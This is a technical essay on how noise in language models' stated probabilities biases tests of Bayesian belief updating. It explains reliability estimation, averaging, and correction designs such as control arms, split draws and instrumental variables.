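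Usually, though, evidence and priors are related. If a model's priors are at all accurate, claims with high priors are more often true, so the evidence more often supports them. The evidence then partly predicts the part of the prior that the noisy measurement misses, which raises the evidence's estimated weight. With a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 between latent prior and evidence strength, and equal variances, the rational model gets an α of 0.75 and a β of 1.125, so it also appears to overreact to the evidence.

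The reliability used to correct this regression has to be calculated from log-odds, not probabilities. A change from 0.50 to 0.54 adds 0.16 to the log-odds, but the same change from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. A few unstable answers near 0 or 1 can therefore account for most of the noise. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the tester has to replace them with less extreme values, and the choice of values affects the result.

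### When the agent's own prior is noisy

Psychologists have also attributed base-rate neglect to noise, but they mean noise inside the person. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed people beads from a hidden box that was mostly blue or mostly green. Participants estimated the probability of each box before seeing any beads and after each of eight beads. The results supported a model in which people remember their prior imprecisely and therefore sensibly give it less weight.

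As with the exam marks, someone who remembers a prior of 0.9 imprecisely should adjust it towards the middle. On Ashinoff and colleagues' account, people make this adjustment, so their α really is below 1. Elicitation noise makes only the regression's estimate of α too low, because the tester doesn't adjust the noisy record of the prior in the same way.

The two cases lead to different final beliefs. If the latent prior is 0.9 and a signal that is 75% accurate points the other way, a rational model's noisy answers will average 0.75, which is correct. A person with a true α of 0.8 will end up at 0.66.

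For any single stated prior, however, base-rate neglect and measurement noise can look alike. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) points out that a person who neglects base rates may become less confident after seeing supporting evidence. With α = 0.8, a belief of 0.9 falls to 0.88 after a supporting signal that is right 55% of the time. A rational model can appear to do the same. In the earlier worked example, the average latent belief behind a stated 0.9 is 0.82. The same signal raises a belief of 0.82 to about 0.85, so the tester records a fall from 0.90 to about 0.85.

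In many laboratory experiments, the tester tells participants the prior, such as how likely each box is. The prior in the regression is then exact, so elicitation noise can't explain an α below 1. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, used such tasks and asked people how sure they were that the correct answer was within one percentage point of their own. Less certain people gave answers closer to 50:50 and responded less to base rates. Their answers also varied more when they faced the same problem again. Making the problems harder, for instance by writing the base rate as an algebraic expression, increased both uncertainty and neglect of base rates. Enke and Graeber don't claim to know whether the noise itself causes the bias or whether people adjust their answers because they are aware of the noise.

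If the tester can't set the prior, changing the order of the evidence can help. When α is below 1, each new piece of evidence reduces the weight of everything before it. With an α of 0.88, which Ashinoff and colleagues used in a simulation, the first of eight beads counts 41% as much as the last. Their participants saw sequences in both orders and gave more weight to recent beads. Independent elicitation noise can't produce this effect, because an error in one stated answer doesn't carry over into the next latent belief. If the model can see its earlier answers, though, the error may carry over.

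### Observed and expected updates

So far the evidence strength has been exact. Real evidence, such as a news article, doesn't come with a known strength, so some testers get it from the model. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, compare pairs of possible answers. The answers might be two novelists, with a stated taste for subtle irony as the evidence. For answers A and B:

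expected update = ln [P(evidence given A) / P(evidence given B)]

observed update = ln [P(A given evidence) / P(B given evidence)] − ln [P(A) / P(B)]

Under Bayes' rule, the observed and expected updates are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over many pairs and pieces of evidence. Imran and colleagues also report the gradient, the slope of observed on expected updates, which should be 1. A model that always updates by half the expected amount has a correlation of 1 but a gradient of 0.5.

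Imran and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the model, as the probability it assigns to each word, so there is no sampling noise. There can still be measurement error, because a model may assign a sentence a low probability after one author's name because of how the sentence is phrased. They acknowledge that word probabilities may not accurately represent beliefs. A tester would have to reword the evidence to measure this error, since repeating the question would give the same probabilities.

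Let b be the true gradient, V the variance of the true expected updates and E the variance of the error in them. Let C be the covariance between that error and the error in the observed updates. Then:

measured gradient = (b × V + C) / (V + E)

Error only in the observed updates lowers the correlation but does not change the gradient. Error only in the expected updates lowers both the correlation and the gradient. Shared error raises the gradient, and pushes it above b when C is greater than b × E. The table uses V = 1 and E = 0.25.

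| True gradient | Unrelated errors | Same error on both sides | Shared error, 1.5 times as large in the observed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

For a rational model, the measured gradient falls below 1 if C is less than E and rises above 1 if C is greater. A smaller covariance is enough to make a model that under-updates look better than it is. If the true gradient is 0.5, C only has to exceed half of E. Even a model that ignores the evidence gets a positive gradient if both sides share an error. This could happen if a phrase and a name often occur together in the model's training text, which would make each more probable after the other for reasons that have little to do with belief.

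Imran and colleagues report gradients between 0.295 and 0.482 for ten small models without chat training. They describe the models as under-updating and say the reason is unclear. The gradient was lower for less probable evidence text, which is consistent with measurement error, since irrelevant differences in wording can add up more in long and unusual sentences.

In most of these models, however, error can't explain the whole shortfall. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, the true gradient can't exceed the measured gradient divided by the square of the correlation. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gradient is 0.457 and the correlation is 0.739, so the limit is 0.84. The limit is below 1 for eight of the ten models. The exceptions are the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, whose low gradients could be due entirely to error.

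A tester who knows the true likelihoods can avoid error in the expected update. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), models played a repeated game against an opponent of one of two types, each with a known probability of choosing each action. These probabilities determined the expected update after each action. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gradient of estimated updates against expected updates was close to 1 in early rounds and lower later. Random error in the estimated beliefs could reduce the correlation but not the gradient, so it can't explain the later fall. The model may really under-update, or the method of reading its beliefs may systematically understate later changes.

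### One rational model, opposite diagnoses

Suppose a tester asks a rational model for its prior, its posterior and the strength of the evidence, all in log-odds. Across questions, latent priors and true evidence strengths are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Every answer has independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so the stated priors and evidence strengths each have a reliability of 0.8.

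| Measure | Correct value | Recorded value | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of update on prior | 0 | −0.20 | overcorrection |
| Excess movement per step, for beliefs near 0.5 | 0 | about +0.03 | overreaction |
| Weight on the prior (α) | 1 | 0.80 | base-rate neglect |
| Weight on the evidence (β) | 1 | 0.80 | underreaction |
| Gradient of observed on expected updates | 1 | 0.80 | under-updating |

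The same random variation in a model's answers would lead a tester using only the first two measures to conclude that the model updates too much, and a tester using only the last two to conclude that it updates too little.

Contradictory results like these suggest noise but don't prove it. An agent with a true α and β of 0.8 would also have a slope of −0.20 and a gradient of 0.80 in log-odds, even with perfect measurement. Enke and Graeber found both kinds of underweighting in people who were unsure of their answers. To distinguish an agent that truly underweights from a rational one with noisy answers, the tester has to measure how much the answers vary when nothing else changes.

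## Measuring how noisy a model's stated beliefs are

A tester measures elicitation noise by asking the model the same question several times in fresh contexts and calculating how much the answers differ. Deciding what to keep the same each time is harder than the calculation, because the measurement needs to capture the errors that change between the recorded prior and the recorded posterior.

### Where the noise comes from

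| Source | What happens | From prior to posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model chooses its words partly at random | Fresh each time |
| Prompt wording | Rephrasing a question changes the answer | Partly persists if both prompts share the wording |
| Answer format | Asking for several estimates gives a different result from asking for one | Mostly persists if both prompts share the format |
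| Rounding | The model favours round numbers | Persists if the belief stays put, changes if it moves |
| Judge model | The judge scores the same text differently on another reading | Fresh in separate readings, shared within one reading |
| Other questions in the prompt | Neighbouring questions influence the answer | Fresh if the neighbours change |
| Earlier answers in the context | The model sticks to a number it can see | Persists |

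Persistent errors do less harm than fresh ones. Let L be the variance of latent beliefs, F the variance of fresh errors, and S the variance of errors that are identical in the prior and the posterior. If b is again the true slope, the earlier formula becomes:

observed slope = (b × L − F) / (L + F + S)

As before, persistent errors cancel in the subtraction, so only fresh ones push a rational model's slope below zero.

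Changing a prompt's wording can shift a model's stated probability more than asking the same prompt again does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely it was that a patient had a given condition. Repeated answers to the same prompt had a root-mean-square difference of 0.09 to 0.11. They then added to the prompt how bad a wrong diagnosis would be, which has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. The new answers differed from the original ones by 0.11 to 0.22, with the largest shift in Llama-4 Scout.

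Answer format also has large effects. When Jhang asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 for a single probability, 42% of its answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates, only 5% of the weighted averages were that extreme. The format changes how spread out the priors are, and reliability depends on that spread, even though a tester who uses one format throughout won't see the effect as noise.

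Testers sometimes put many questions in one prompt to save money. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated items in groups of ten on a scale from −10 to 10. The same item's rating varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which the paper attributes to the other items in the group.

When a judge model scores the tested model's text, both models add noise. Rerunning the judge on the same text measures only the judge's inconsistency, while rerunning the tested model and judging the new text captures both sources. Averaging ten judge scores of one text therefore doesn't remove the noise from the tested model's having produced that particular text.

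Which of these count as error depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the statistics of this choice, points out that agreement between runs of one prompt on one model only shows what further runs of that prompt on that model would give. It also warns that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is no longer the same measuring instrument.

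When a tester repeats a question to measure noise for a belief-updating test, the repeats should vary whatever differs between the prior call and the posterior call, and hold fixed whatever the calls share. This is only partly possible, because adding the evidence changes the prompt and may change the effect of its wording. Suppose L is 0.04, and sampling noise and wording errors each have a variance of 0.01. If the wording errors carry over fully from the prior call to the posterior call, a rational model's slope is −0.01 / 0.06 = −0.17. If the evidence makes the wording errors in the two calls unrelated, the slope is −0.02 / 0.06 = −0.33. A tester who repeats an identical prompt will expect −0.17, and one who rewords it each time will expect −0.33. The correct value is probably between the two, so a careful tester measures noise both ways.

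### Why temperature zero hides noise

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so repeated answers are usually identical, the measured reliability is 1, and the noise appears to be gone.

Suppose a model would normally answer "60%" with probability 0.55 and "70%" with probability 0.45, for an average of 64.5%. At temperature zero, it always answers 60%. If the tester adds an irrelevant sentence that makes 70% slightly more likely than 60%, the model always answers 70% and appears to have updated by ten points. The posterior contains a new error that was not in the prior, so it biases the slope like any other noise. Repeating either prompt would not reveal the error, because the answer would be the same each time.

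*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) therefore measures sampling noise and wording noise separately, the first with ten random seeds and a fixed wording, the second with thirty wordings at temperature zero. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that some models gave byte-identical outputs across 40 reruns, which gives a correlation of 1.00. It calls this "code-stability" to distinguish it from agreement between different versions of a test.

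Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced model updates as further causes of variation. It also warns that a provider may return a cached reply instead of running the model again, which makes a noisy model look perfectly consistent.

Raising the temperature may not expose the problem either. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's ratings barely varied at any temperature from 0 to 2. Temperature only spreads out the probabilities a model already assigns, and this model put nearly all its probability on one answer. It makes sense to measure noise at the same temperature as the main test, and to vary the wording as well.

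### Estimating reliability

The invented answers below come from asking six questions three times each.

| Question | First | Second | Third | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0075 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0225 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.0025 |
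| F | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.0100 |

With k askings per question, the tester calculates:

noise variance = average of the variances within questions

latent variance = variance of the question averages − noise variance / k

The noise variance here is 0.010. The six averages have a variance of 0.044, but each is an average of three noisy answers and so still contains a third of the noise variance. The latent variance is therefore 0.044 − 0.0033 = 0.0407. Reliability, also called the intraclass correlation, is the latent variance divided by the sum of the latent and noise variances, or 0.0407 / (0.0407 + 0.010) = 0.80. This is the one-way version, which treats the three askings as interchangeable. That is appropriate here because each asking takes place in a fresh context, so their order doesn't matter.

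Six questions are far too few to estimate reliability precisely. The usual 95% interval for reliability, which assumes bell curves, runs from 0.44 to 0.97, so the spurious slope of a rational model could be anywhere from −0.56 to −0.03. With 100 questions and the same estimated reliability, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.85. If the answers are far from bell-shaped, the tester can instead get an interval by resampling whole questions with replacement and recalculating the reliability many times.

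For a fixed number of model calls, it's better to ask many questions two or three times than a few questions many times. With 300 calls and a true reliability of 0.8, the standard error of the reliability estimate is about 0.03 for 150 questions asked twice or 100 asked three times, and about 0.045 for 30 asked ten times. The repeated questions should be a random sample of those in the main test, since reliability depends on the question set.

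The estimated latent variance can be negative, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) notes for the same calculation applied to coding tests. This happens when the questions hardly differ, and it means the data can't distinguish the reliability from zero. When a model's refusals leave a question with fewer than two valid answers, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* leaves the noise undefined, because recording it as zero would make refusal look like perfect consistency.

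### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging k independent answers divides the noise variance by k. If R is the reliability of one answer, the reliability of the average follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists, Charles Spearman and William Brown, published separately in 1910:

reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

If R = 0.8 and the model is asked five times, the average of its answers has a reliability of 4 / 4.2 = 0.952. This shrinks a rational model's spurious slope from −0.20 to about −0.05.

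| Askings averaged | Reliability, from R = 0.8 | Spurious slope | Reliability, from R = 0.5 | Spurious slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | −0.11 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The first few repetitions help most, but noisier models need more, which may be why researchers recommend such different numbers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, finds little gain in accuracy beyond a handful of forecasts per question and uses ten. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that repeated scoring by judge models keeps helping until about 20 trials.

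The formula requires independent errors, and several estimates in one response aren't independent. Jhang's format asks for five estimates in one response and takes their weighted average. If the estimates were independent and equally weighted, that average would vary less than half as much as a single answer. When Jhang repeated a sample of the prompts, the typical difference between two askings fell only from 9.6 percentage points with single answers to 7.7 with five estimates for Qwen3-8B, and it rose from 7.7 to 9.5 for OLMo-2. Five separate calls cost more than one call with five estimates, but they reduce noise in a way that the single call doesn't.

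Averaging also does not remove persistent errors. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity to forecast events and their opposites, whose probabilities should add up to 1. Averaging ten independent forecasts reduced the squared inconsistency by 76%. If independent noise had caused all of the inconsistency, the reduction would have been 90%, so about 85% of it was noise, and averaging more forecasts would not remove the rest.

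In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models to estimate the coefficients of a regression, such as how strongly a house's features affect its price. Differences between draws made up less than 3% of the total variance in all five benchmarks where they measured this. Averaging 20 draws made the estimates no more accurate, because each draw contained nearly the same error. A main cause of this error was that the models estimated each feature's effect on its own, when the task was to estimate it with the other features held fixed.

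These were coefficients, but the distinction also applies to probabilities. A model can be reliable and still wrong, because reliability only measures whether it repeats its answers. A steady error in the prior doesn't create the noise artefact in the update-on-prior slope, but it can still leave the priors miscalibrated, which biases the slope for the separate reason given at the start.

### How noisy recent models are

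Researchers report noise in different units, so comparing their results requires conversion. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average absolute difference between two answers is 1.13 times the noise's standard deviation, and the root-mean-square difference is 1.41 times. The first factor applies to Jhang's figures and the second to those of Yamin and colleagues, assuming they compared pairs of answers.

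For GPT-5.1 with Perplexity, accuracy gives an indirect estimate of the noise. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Averaging ten forecasts removes nine tenths of the noise variance from this score. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.142, which implies a noise variance of 0.011.

| Model | Task | Noise SD | Spurious slope if latent SD is 0.20 |
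|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | everyday scenarios | 0.085 | −0.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | everyday scenarios | 0.068 | −0.10 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | everyday scenarios | 0.020 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | medical diagnosis | 0.078 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | medical diagnosis | 0.064 | −0.09 |
| Llama-4 Scout | medical diagnosis | 0.071 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | medical diagnosis | 0.064 | −0.09 |
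| GPT-5.1 with Perplexity | forecasting | 0.105 | −0.22 |

The last column is only an illustration, because it assumes the same spread of latent beliefs everywhere. On the everyday scenarios, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 gave very low or very high answers so often that the true spread was probably wider than assumed, which would make the artefact smaller. Jhang's repeated sample covered only 20 scenarios. Even so, the noise in most of these models is large enough to matter in a test where researchers interpret slopes of 0.1.

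Yamin and colleagues used each model's stated probabilities and diagnoses to infer how it weighed missed illnesses against false alarms. To check whether noise affected their conclusions, they replaced single answers with averages of five, which changed the inferred weights by less than 2%. The slope is more sensitive to noise because the same noise appears in both the predictor and the update. With the noise levels in the table, averaging five answers would move a rational model's slope from roughly −0.11 to −0.02.

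Survey studies report reliability directly, though for ratings instead of probabilities. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer 20 times as each of 30 imaginary respondents. Reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models, with a median of 0.87. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) repeated two survey items ten times for 340 simulated respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had reliabilities of at least 0.97 on both items. GPT-5.4-mini had 0.60 on one (interval 0.56 to 0.64) and 0.77 on the other, a difference that a single figure for the model would not have shown.

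A median can also hide large noise on a minority of questions. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), four models each forecast six times whether each of 150 cancer trials would be completed. Every model's median standard deviation per trial was about 0.02, but DeepSeek's answers jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials. Even if only one of the six answers was at the opposite end in each of those trials, DeepSeek's average noise variance would be at least 0.035, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.19. The slope depends on the average variance, so a tester should report that instead of the median.

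### Errors that don't fit the classical model

Models often round their stated beliefs, which violates the classical error model because rounding errors don't average zero at every latent belief and aren't independent between answers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the probabilities that two open models assigned to confidence ratings from 0 to 100, and found that multiples of five received over 92% of the probability given to the top candidates. Zou and Liu found only 28 distinct values among 306 elicited coefficients.

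Rounding to the nearest 0.05 produces errors of up to 0.025, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. If latent beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20, that is only 0.5% of the total variance, and the spurious slope is at most −0.005. Rounding matters more in other ways:

- A model whose belief moves from 0.51 to 0.52 reports 0.50 both times, so a small update disappears.
- A model whose belief is 0.52 and barely fluctuates reports 0.50 at every asking. The tester measures no noise, and averaging doesn't recover the 0.02.
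- In log-odds, rounding an answer near 0 or 1 causes a much larger error than rounding one near 0.5.

Some noise helps with the second problem, because rounding is harder to correct when a model's answers barely vary. If the unrounded answer fluctuates with a standard deviation of at least 0.025, it sometimes lands nearer 0.55 than 0.50, and the average of many rounded answers comes very close to 0.52.

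A different problem arises near 0 and 1, where errors can push answers only toward the middle of the scale. If a model is internally certain that a claim is true, for example, error can only lower its answer. Its answers might average 0.97, which is by definition its latent belief, even though an answer of 1 would describe the model better. Averaging more answers makes the estimate of 0.97 more precise but no closer to 1.

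Noise also has to shrink near 0 and 1, because answers that average p can't have a standard deviation above the square root of p × (1 − p). This limit is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.14 when p is 0.98. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) builds this shrinking noise into its simulations. DeepSeek's jumps between 0% and 100% come close to the limit. Although the individual answers are extreme, the latent belief behind them may be near the middle, where the limit is highest.

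The slope formula still holds when noise is uneven, provided that the errors average zero at each latent belief. The formula then uses the average noise variance over all questions. Suppose half the questions have a noise standard deviation of 0.02 and the other half 0.14. The average variance is 0.01, the same as if every question had a standard deviation of 0.10, so the spurious slope in the worked example is still −0.20. However, the adjustment of individual answers is no longer correct. The earlier calculation reduced a stated 0.9 to an expected 0.82 on the assumption that noise was equal everywhere. If the noise is much smaller near 1, an answer of 0.9 needs less adjustment.

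### Measurement error or an unsettled belief?

All of this treats the average answer as the model's real belief and the scatter as error. *Focus particles and scalar inferences* takes this view, describing variation between runs as "noise around a single fixed judgment". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives it some support. The probabilities Gemma 3 assigned to the words of its answers explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence. Its internal activity explained a further 38%, so the stated numbers partly reflect something more stable than the choice of words.

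The other view is that the model has no settled belief and forms a new one on each run. This view seems more natural for models that reason at length before answering. One run may consider a drug's side effects while another may not, and each final number may be a fair summary of the reasoning before it. This view also seems to describe DeepSeek's jumps better, because an average of 50% would be an answer the model never gives.

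Averaging forecasts can improve accuracy even if there is no fixed belief behind the answers, so the improvement doesn't show whether such a belief exists. *AIA Forecaster* points out that a forecast of 50% beats an even mixture of 0% and 100% whatever the outcome. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 50% forecast always scores 0.25 and the mixture averages 0.50.

When a test collects the prior and posterior in separate calls, the choice between the two views doesn't affect the slope, because on either view the second call doesn't start from the accidental part of the first answer. The choice does matter within a single conversation. If a model has reasoned its way to 0.9 and that reasoning is still in its context, the unsettled-belief view implies that 0.9 is the model's current belief. A predictable fall to 0.82 would then be a real failure of rationality, and it would be a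 mistake to subtract it as noise.

Once a number is in the context, it can also affect what the model does. Yamin and colleagues gave models their own probability estimates from an earlier, separate call and asked for a diagnosis. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 made decisions that matched its stated probability and inferred costs in every case, up from 75% when it didn't see the number.

A user who sees one answer faces the same uncertainty. With a noise standard deviation of 0.10, a single answer will usually be within 0.20 of the average, and an average of five within 0.09. Suppose a model's answers about whether a treatment will work average 0.55, and patients go ahead if they see a number above 0.5. About three in ten would see a lower number and decline the treatment. On both the measurement-error view and the unsettled view, these patients should ask several times. On the first view,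 they should use the average. On the second, they should treat the spread itself as information, because no single number represents what the model thinks.

A model's stated uncertainty can't replace repeated questioning as a measure of noise. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) had eleven models estimate statistics such as disease rates and salaries, with a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Close agreement between repeated answers doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the 20 nearly identical draws in Zou and Liu's experiment show.

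## Designs that keep noise out of the slope

Averaging repeated answers shrinks the noise artefact but doesn't remove it completely. A tester can remove it by keeping the predictor's error out of the update, which usually takes one more answer per question. In the worked example, with a reliability of 0.8 and a true slope of +0.10, the ordinary regression gives −0.12, which makes an entrenched model seem to overcorrect. A good design should bring the estimate back to +0.10, or at least make it positive.

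### A control arm without evidence

The tester collects a stated prior for each question, then asks again in two separate calls, one with the evidence and one without it (the control arm). The tester regresses updates on priors in each arm.

Nothing has changed the latent belief in the control arm, so its slope of −0.20 is pure artefact. The evidence arm has the same artefact plus the real effect, and its slope is −0.12. Subtracting one from the other leaves R × b:

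−0.12 − (−0.20) = 0.08

Dividing by R gives the true slope. If the errors are independent, the control arm's slope is −(1 − R), so it can also be used to calculate R. Here R is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, so the true slope is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10.

Researchers who study corrections of misinformation use control groups for a similar purpose, but a person who has read a correction can't also serve as a control. A language model can answer the same question in both arms, starting from the same stated prior. If the evidence moves latent beliefs with a standard deviation of about 0.10, this pairing needs a third as many questions as two separate groups would for the same precision.

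The control call should match the evidence call in everything except the evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares forecasts made with and without a news item, but the two prompts also give different dates for today. The prompt without news uses the question's date, and the prompt with news uses the article's later date. The later date is itself informative, because an event that has to happen before a deadline becomes less likely as time passes without it. A control for this test would give the later date and leave out the news.

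Extra text can also shift an answer without containing any relevant information. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how models revise beliefs about a biased coin. To test whether new tosses or merely more text had changed a belief, they replaced the tosses with a passage of the same length about a town library.

The control call should also hide the first answer, since a model that sees it may repeat it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then to choose again after seeing advice from another model. In their baseline condition, "xx" replaced both the advice and the first answer, so any change of answer came from random sampling or from small differences between the prompts. When the first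 answer was visible and the advice was still hidden, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer. A tester who used this second condition as a control would find no noise to subtract.

The control arms in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* tested whether extra text alone would move the model's estimates. In 4,545 cases, the researchers either told the model that there were no new measurements or repeated the old ones. The first message changed no estimate, and the second changed estimates by 0.74 percentage points on average. But the model could see its earlier estimate, and the researchers had switched off random sampling, so these results don't show that the earlier estimates were free of noise.

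Jhang uses a measure in which the prior cancels out. Each scenario has a strengthening sentence and a weakening one, and Jhang averages the movements in the expected directions. If the prior is 0.5 and the posteriors are 0.7 and 0.4, the average movement is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. This is half the gap between the posteriors, so any recorded prior would give the same result. Across 15 combinations of model and access method, beliefs moved 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Noise in the prior doesn't affect this measure, but the measure gives only the strength of the response, so testing whether high and low beliefs behave differently still requires a slope.

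### Split draws

A control answer is really a second draw of the prior, and the split-draw design uses it as one. The tester asks for the prior twice in independent contexts. The first draw is the predictor, and the tester subtracts the second draw from the posterior to get the update. As before, P is the latent prior, U is the latent update, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the first prior and the posterior. Let e₃ be the error in the second prior draw:

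predictor = P + e₁

update = (P + U + e₂) − (P + e₃) = U + e₂ − e₃

The two lines share no error, so their covariance is b × Var(P) = 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. Dividing this by the variance of a stated prior, 0.05, gives a slope of 0.08. If the control answers serve as the second draws, this slope is exactly the difference between the slopes of the two arms.

Noise still weakens the slope, from 0.10 to 0.08, but it can't reverse the sign, and a rational model's slope is zero. The sign therefore shows whether a model is entrenched or overcorrects, even if the tester doesn't know the reliability. With ten draws of the prior, the tester can average five for the predictor and the other five for the update, which raises the slope to 0.095.

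The same method corrects comparisons between groups of questions. The entrenched model's beliefs appeared to fall by 0.048 when measured from a first draw of 0.9. The second draws for these questions average 0.82 and the posteriors average 0.852, so measuring from the second draw gives the true rise of 0.032.

Split draws require that the first draw's error be unrelated to the other two errors, or at least related to both equally. When it isn't, the slope becomes:

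slope = R × b + [Cov(e₁, e₂) − Cov(e₁, e₃)] / variance of stated prior

Prompt wording can upset this balance. In the earlier example with both kinds of error, sampling noise and wording errors each had a variance of 0.01, and latent beliefs had a variance of 0.04. If both prior draws use the same wording and adding the evidence completely changes the wording's effect, the two priors share an error that the posterior lacks, and a rational model's slope is −0.01 / 0.06 = −0.17. If the posterior instead shares its wording error with the first draw but not with the second, the slope is +0.17. Using a different, randomly chosen wording for each of the three calls avoids both problems.

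At temperature zero, the second draw usually equals the first, so the design reduces to the ordinary regression and has the same bias. In tests that use a judge model, the second draw has to come from a new run of the tested model, not just a second score of the same text.

### The second draw as an instrument

The split-draw slope is too small because noise in the predictor still inflates the denominator, a distortion econometricians call errors-in-variables bias. Their usual remedy is an instrument, a second variable that tracks the latent prior but doesn't share the predictor's measurement error. A second draw of the prior is a natural choice.

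The tester calculates the update from the first draw in the ordinary way, then replaces both parts of the slope formula:

instrumented slope = Cov(update, second draw) / Cov(first draw, second draw)

The update contains e₁ but the second draw doesn't, so the numerator is b × Var(P) = 0.004. The two draws share only the latent prior, so the denominator is Var(P) = 0.04. The ratio is 0.10, the true slope. In effect, the tester uses the second draw to predict the first and keeps only the predictable part, which doesn't contain e₁.

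The next table compares the designs on the worked example with different true slopes.

| Method | b = −0.10 | b = 0 | b = +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Control arm, difference between slopes | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Control arm, difference divided by R | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Split draws | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Second draw as an instrument | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

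The tester must not compute the update from the same draw that serves as the instrument. If the tester subtracts the second draw from the posterior and also uses it as the instrument, that draw's error enters both the update and the instrument. The estimate is then (0.004 − 0.01) / 0.04 = −0.15, which is worse than the estimate from the ordinary regression.

It seems wasteful to use one draw only as a predictor and the other only as an instrument, since neither is better than the other. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a method that uses both draws in both roles. For a belief test, the tester enters each question into the data twice. The first entry calculates the update from the first draw and uses the second as the instrument, and the second entry swaps them. Both entries go into one regression:

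slope = [Cov(posterior − first, second) + Cov(posterior − second, first)] / [2 × Cov(first, second)]

The expected answer is still 0.10, but with 1,000 questions and evidence that shifts latent beliefs by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error falls from about 0.032 to 0.028. The tester has to specify in the statistical software that each question's two entries belong together, or the software will treat them as 2,000 independent questions and report too small an error.

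Gillen and colleagues designed the method for experiments on people. They used data from the Caltech Cohort Study, which repeatedly surveys the university's students and pays them according to their answers. When they replicated three classic experiments and allowed for measurement error, the results changed substantially. A person asked twice may remember the first answer and repeat it, but a language model in a fresh context can't, so its sampling errors are independent.

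Most statistical worries about instruments concern weak ones, which barely track the variable of interest. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021), a study of methods in economics, concludes that standard methods should work well for correcting measurement error if reliability is reasonably high. They can fail when the questions hardly differ, because reliability is then low. With 100 questions and a reliability of 0.1, the covariance in the denominator could easily come out near zero or negative, and the estimate would be meaningless.

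An invalid instrument does more damage. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) treats repeated measurements as a special kind of instrument and warns that wrongly assuming an instrument is valid can cause a large bias, even where measurement error had caused only a small one. In a belief test, someone else's forecast, such as a prediction-market price, is a tempting but invalid instrument. The price correlates with the model's prior and doesn't share its sampling noise, but it also reflects facts the model hasn't yet learned.

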